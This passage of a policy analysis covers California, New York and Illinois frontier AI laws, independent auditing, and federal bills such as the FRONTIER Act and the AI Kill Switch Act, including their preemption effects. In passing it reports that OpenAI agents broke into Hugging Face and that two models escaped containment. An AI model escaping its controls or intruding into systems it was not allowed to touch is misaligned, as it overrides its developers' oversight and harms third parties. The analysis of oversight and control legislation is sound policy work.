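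California is willing to require audits in other AI laws. SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day later, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It also lets children who suffer actual harm sue. WilmerHale counts California as the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, with a law on independent verification of AI.

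Staying independent of AI companies may be expensive for auditors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the credits free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as those in the attack. A small auditor could hardly pay that much itself, but accepting free credits makes it depend on the company it is checking.

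In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government should do this work at first, because a private market for independent assurance does not yet exist. Private firms could gradually take over, with government approval. Starting with the government would avoid dependence on developers' money, but the government would need technical staff, whom AI companies can usually pay more.

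### What Congress has proposed

None of the proposals in this table is law.

| Proposal | Stage | Checks on developers | Power over models | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits of compliance and adequacy | No separate emergency power | Blocks laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Yearly compliance audits; adequacy assessments for the very largest developers | Commerce Secretary can suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Blocks state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
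| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Ability to slow or shut down a model | Homeland Security can order emergency action | Not a central feature |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text | Duty of care | Government can block some releases | Overrides state AI laws |

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), already went further than the Illinois law. Its definition of an audit covers whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the developer followed the rules.

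Representatives Obernolte and Trahan then turned the frontier part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House sent it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties by company size and would require a yearly compliance audit for developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. Its wording closely follows the Illinois clause, including the restrictions on note-taking and the requirement for "demonstrated competence", and it adds access to the company's staff and computer systems. A clause from a state disclosure law therefore probably helped to shape a federal bill that goes much further, although the same advisers may have worked on both.

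The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

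On a simple reading, the verifier compares a model's expected benefits with the probability of a disaster multiplied by its cost. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but might contribute to a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. The verifier would have to tell these probabilities apart for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

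The bill gives verifiers some reason to be strict. A verifier could lose its licence if models it assessed fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But it could not be sued over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, but it also gives them less to lose from a careless assessment.

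A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

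This would be a capability control, but with limits that the June 2026 export order against Anthropic lacked. The Secretary would have to explain the basis for each order and what would end it, and the developer could get a hearing. The bill would also make such orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

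The Senate proposal is vaguer. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would require companies to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and would let the government block some releases. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

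### How preemption could raise or freeze the standard

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The effect of a ceiling depends on how strict the federal standard is. The FRONTIER Act would currently raise the standard in all three states with frontier laws. Under the bill, a 30-day breach could cost a developer $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation under state law. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports and enforce the federal duties.

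The bill also defines an incident more broadly. Losing control of a model would qualify, whereas the state laws require that the loss of control cause death or injury. The bill would therefore probably cover the Hugging Face break-in. The June draft already had this wording before OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped containment, so the disclosure cannot explain the sponsors' choice.

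But negotiations could still weaken the federal standard. Suppose Congress removed the adequacy assessments and emergency orders to win votes but kept the preemption clause. Developers would face roughly the Illinois rules nationwide, and no state could strengthen them if the first audits showed they were too weak. Illinois's condition that a federal substitute must include audits would not help, because a condition in state law cannot exempt the state from an express federal ban.

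How much the states would lose depends on the wording of the federal law. The Great American AI Act would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, including California's requirement to publish summaries of training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn current minimum standards into a federal maximum. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the bill the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would displace so many state laws.

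The sponsors narrowed the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause to transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. States could keep laws that protect children or regulate how people use AI. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause is meant to preempt, but it refers to "new substantive obligations", so it is not entirely clear whether the clause covers duties already in force. The summary no longer mentions a time limit on preemption, so a weak compromise might last longer than it would have under the June draft.

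The revision won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions in a statement published by Capitol Releases. This is some evidence that disclosure laws create allies for stricter rules, since organisations that specialise in audits now lobby for them. AI companies are lobbying too. WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met President Trump on 30 September and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

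### The first year of disclosure

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the public still has no official count of the incidents developers have reported under it. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029. The most visible test of SB 53 so far went badly, because the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

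The state also has no routine way of checking what companies publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Governor Newsom's opinion that the bill "does a little, not enough." That opinion makes him less likely to treat the law as final, although he did not add mandatory frontier audits the following year.

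Ziosi and colleagues' November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report is mainly a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It calls the law a critical first step that should not be the last. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. We would expect such recommendations if disclosure leads to stricter rules, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had already recommended a "trust but verify" approach in June 2025, before SB 53 became law.

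These laws also build expertise, giving both the state and the companies it regulates people who understand the law. One writer of the Carnegie report now works for the California office that receives incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, one of two private scorecards from December 2025, provides a baseline from just before SB 53 applied. It gives each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing its training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

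A panel of experts grades companies' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+ overall, and none scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable AI. Later scores could show whether practices improved after SB 53, but they would be weak evidence that the law caused any improvement. Much of what the Stanford index measures, including training data, is outside the law, and a company's safety grade can change for many reasons.

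California included a way to revise SB 53, though a weaker one than its legislators first planned. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change some of its rules. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. Any change therefore needs another vote, and companies can lobby again before it.

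### Stronger checks, but controls only in bills

The sequence supports the hypothesis that disclosure rules are a stepping stone to verification rules. If disclosure had satisfied legislators completely, they would have had little reason to keep working on how to check disclosures.

The evidence is much weaker for controls on models. California, New York and Illinois have not added a limit on releases since enacting their current frontier laws. New York is the clearest case of substitution, because Governor Hochul and the legislature replaced a release ban with disclosure duties. But the ban was in the first version of the RAISE Act, before any American frontier transparency law existed. Its removal shows that legislators can trade a control for disclosure. It does not show that an existing disclosure law stops them from adopting a control later.

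Events outside the transparency laws probably created more demand for controls than the laws did. The White House began to consider a power over releases after Anthropic restricted Mythos. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). That disclosure, which SB 53 did not require, led to a proposed control. The state laws contributed more to the text of the federal bills than to the alarm that prompted them.

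Fourteen months is also too short to tell whether disclosure is delaying stricter rules or preparing for them. A better test will come in 2028, when Illinois developers face their first audits and California's system for designating auditors should be ready. If the audits find serious failures and legislators respond only by asking for longer reports, disclosure will look more like a substitute for stricter rules. There will be much better support for the view that disclosure leads to stricter rules if legislators set a minimum standard for safeguards and cite the audits as the reason. Federal preemption could prevent this test from taking place in the states.
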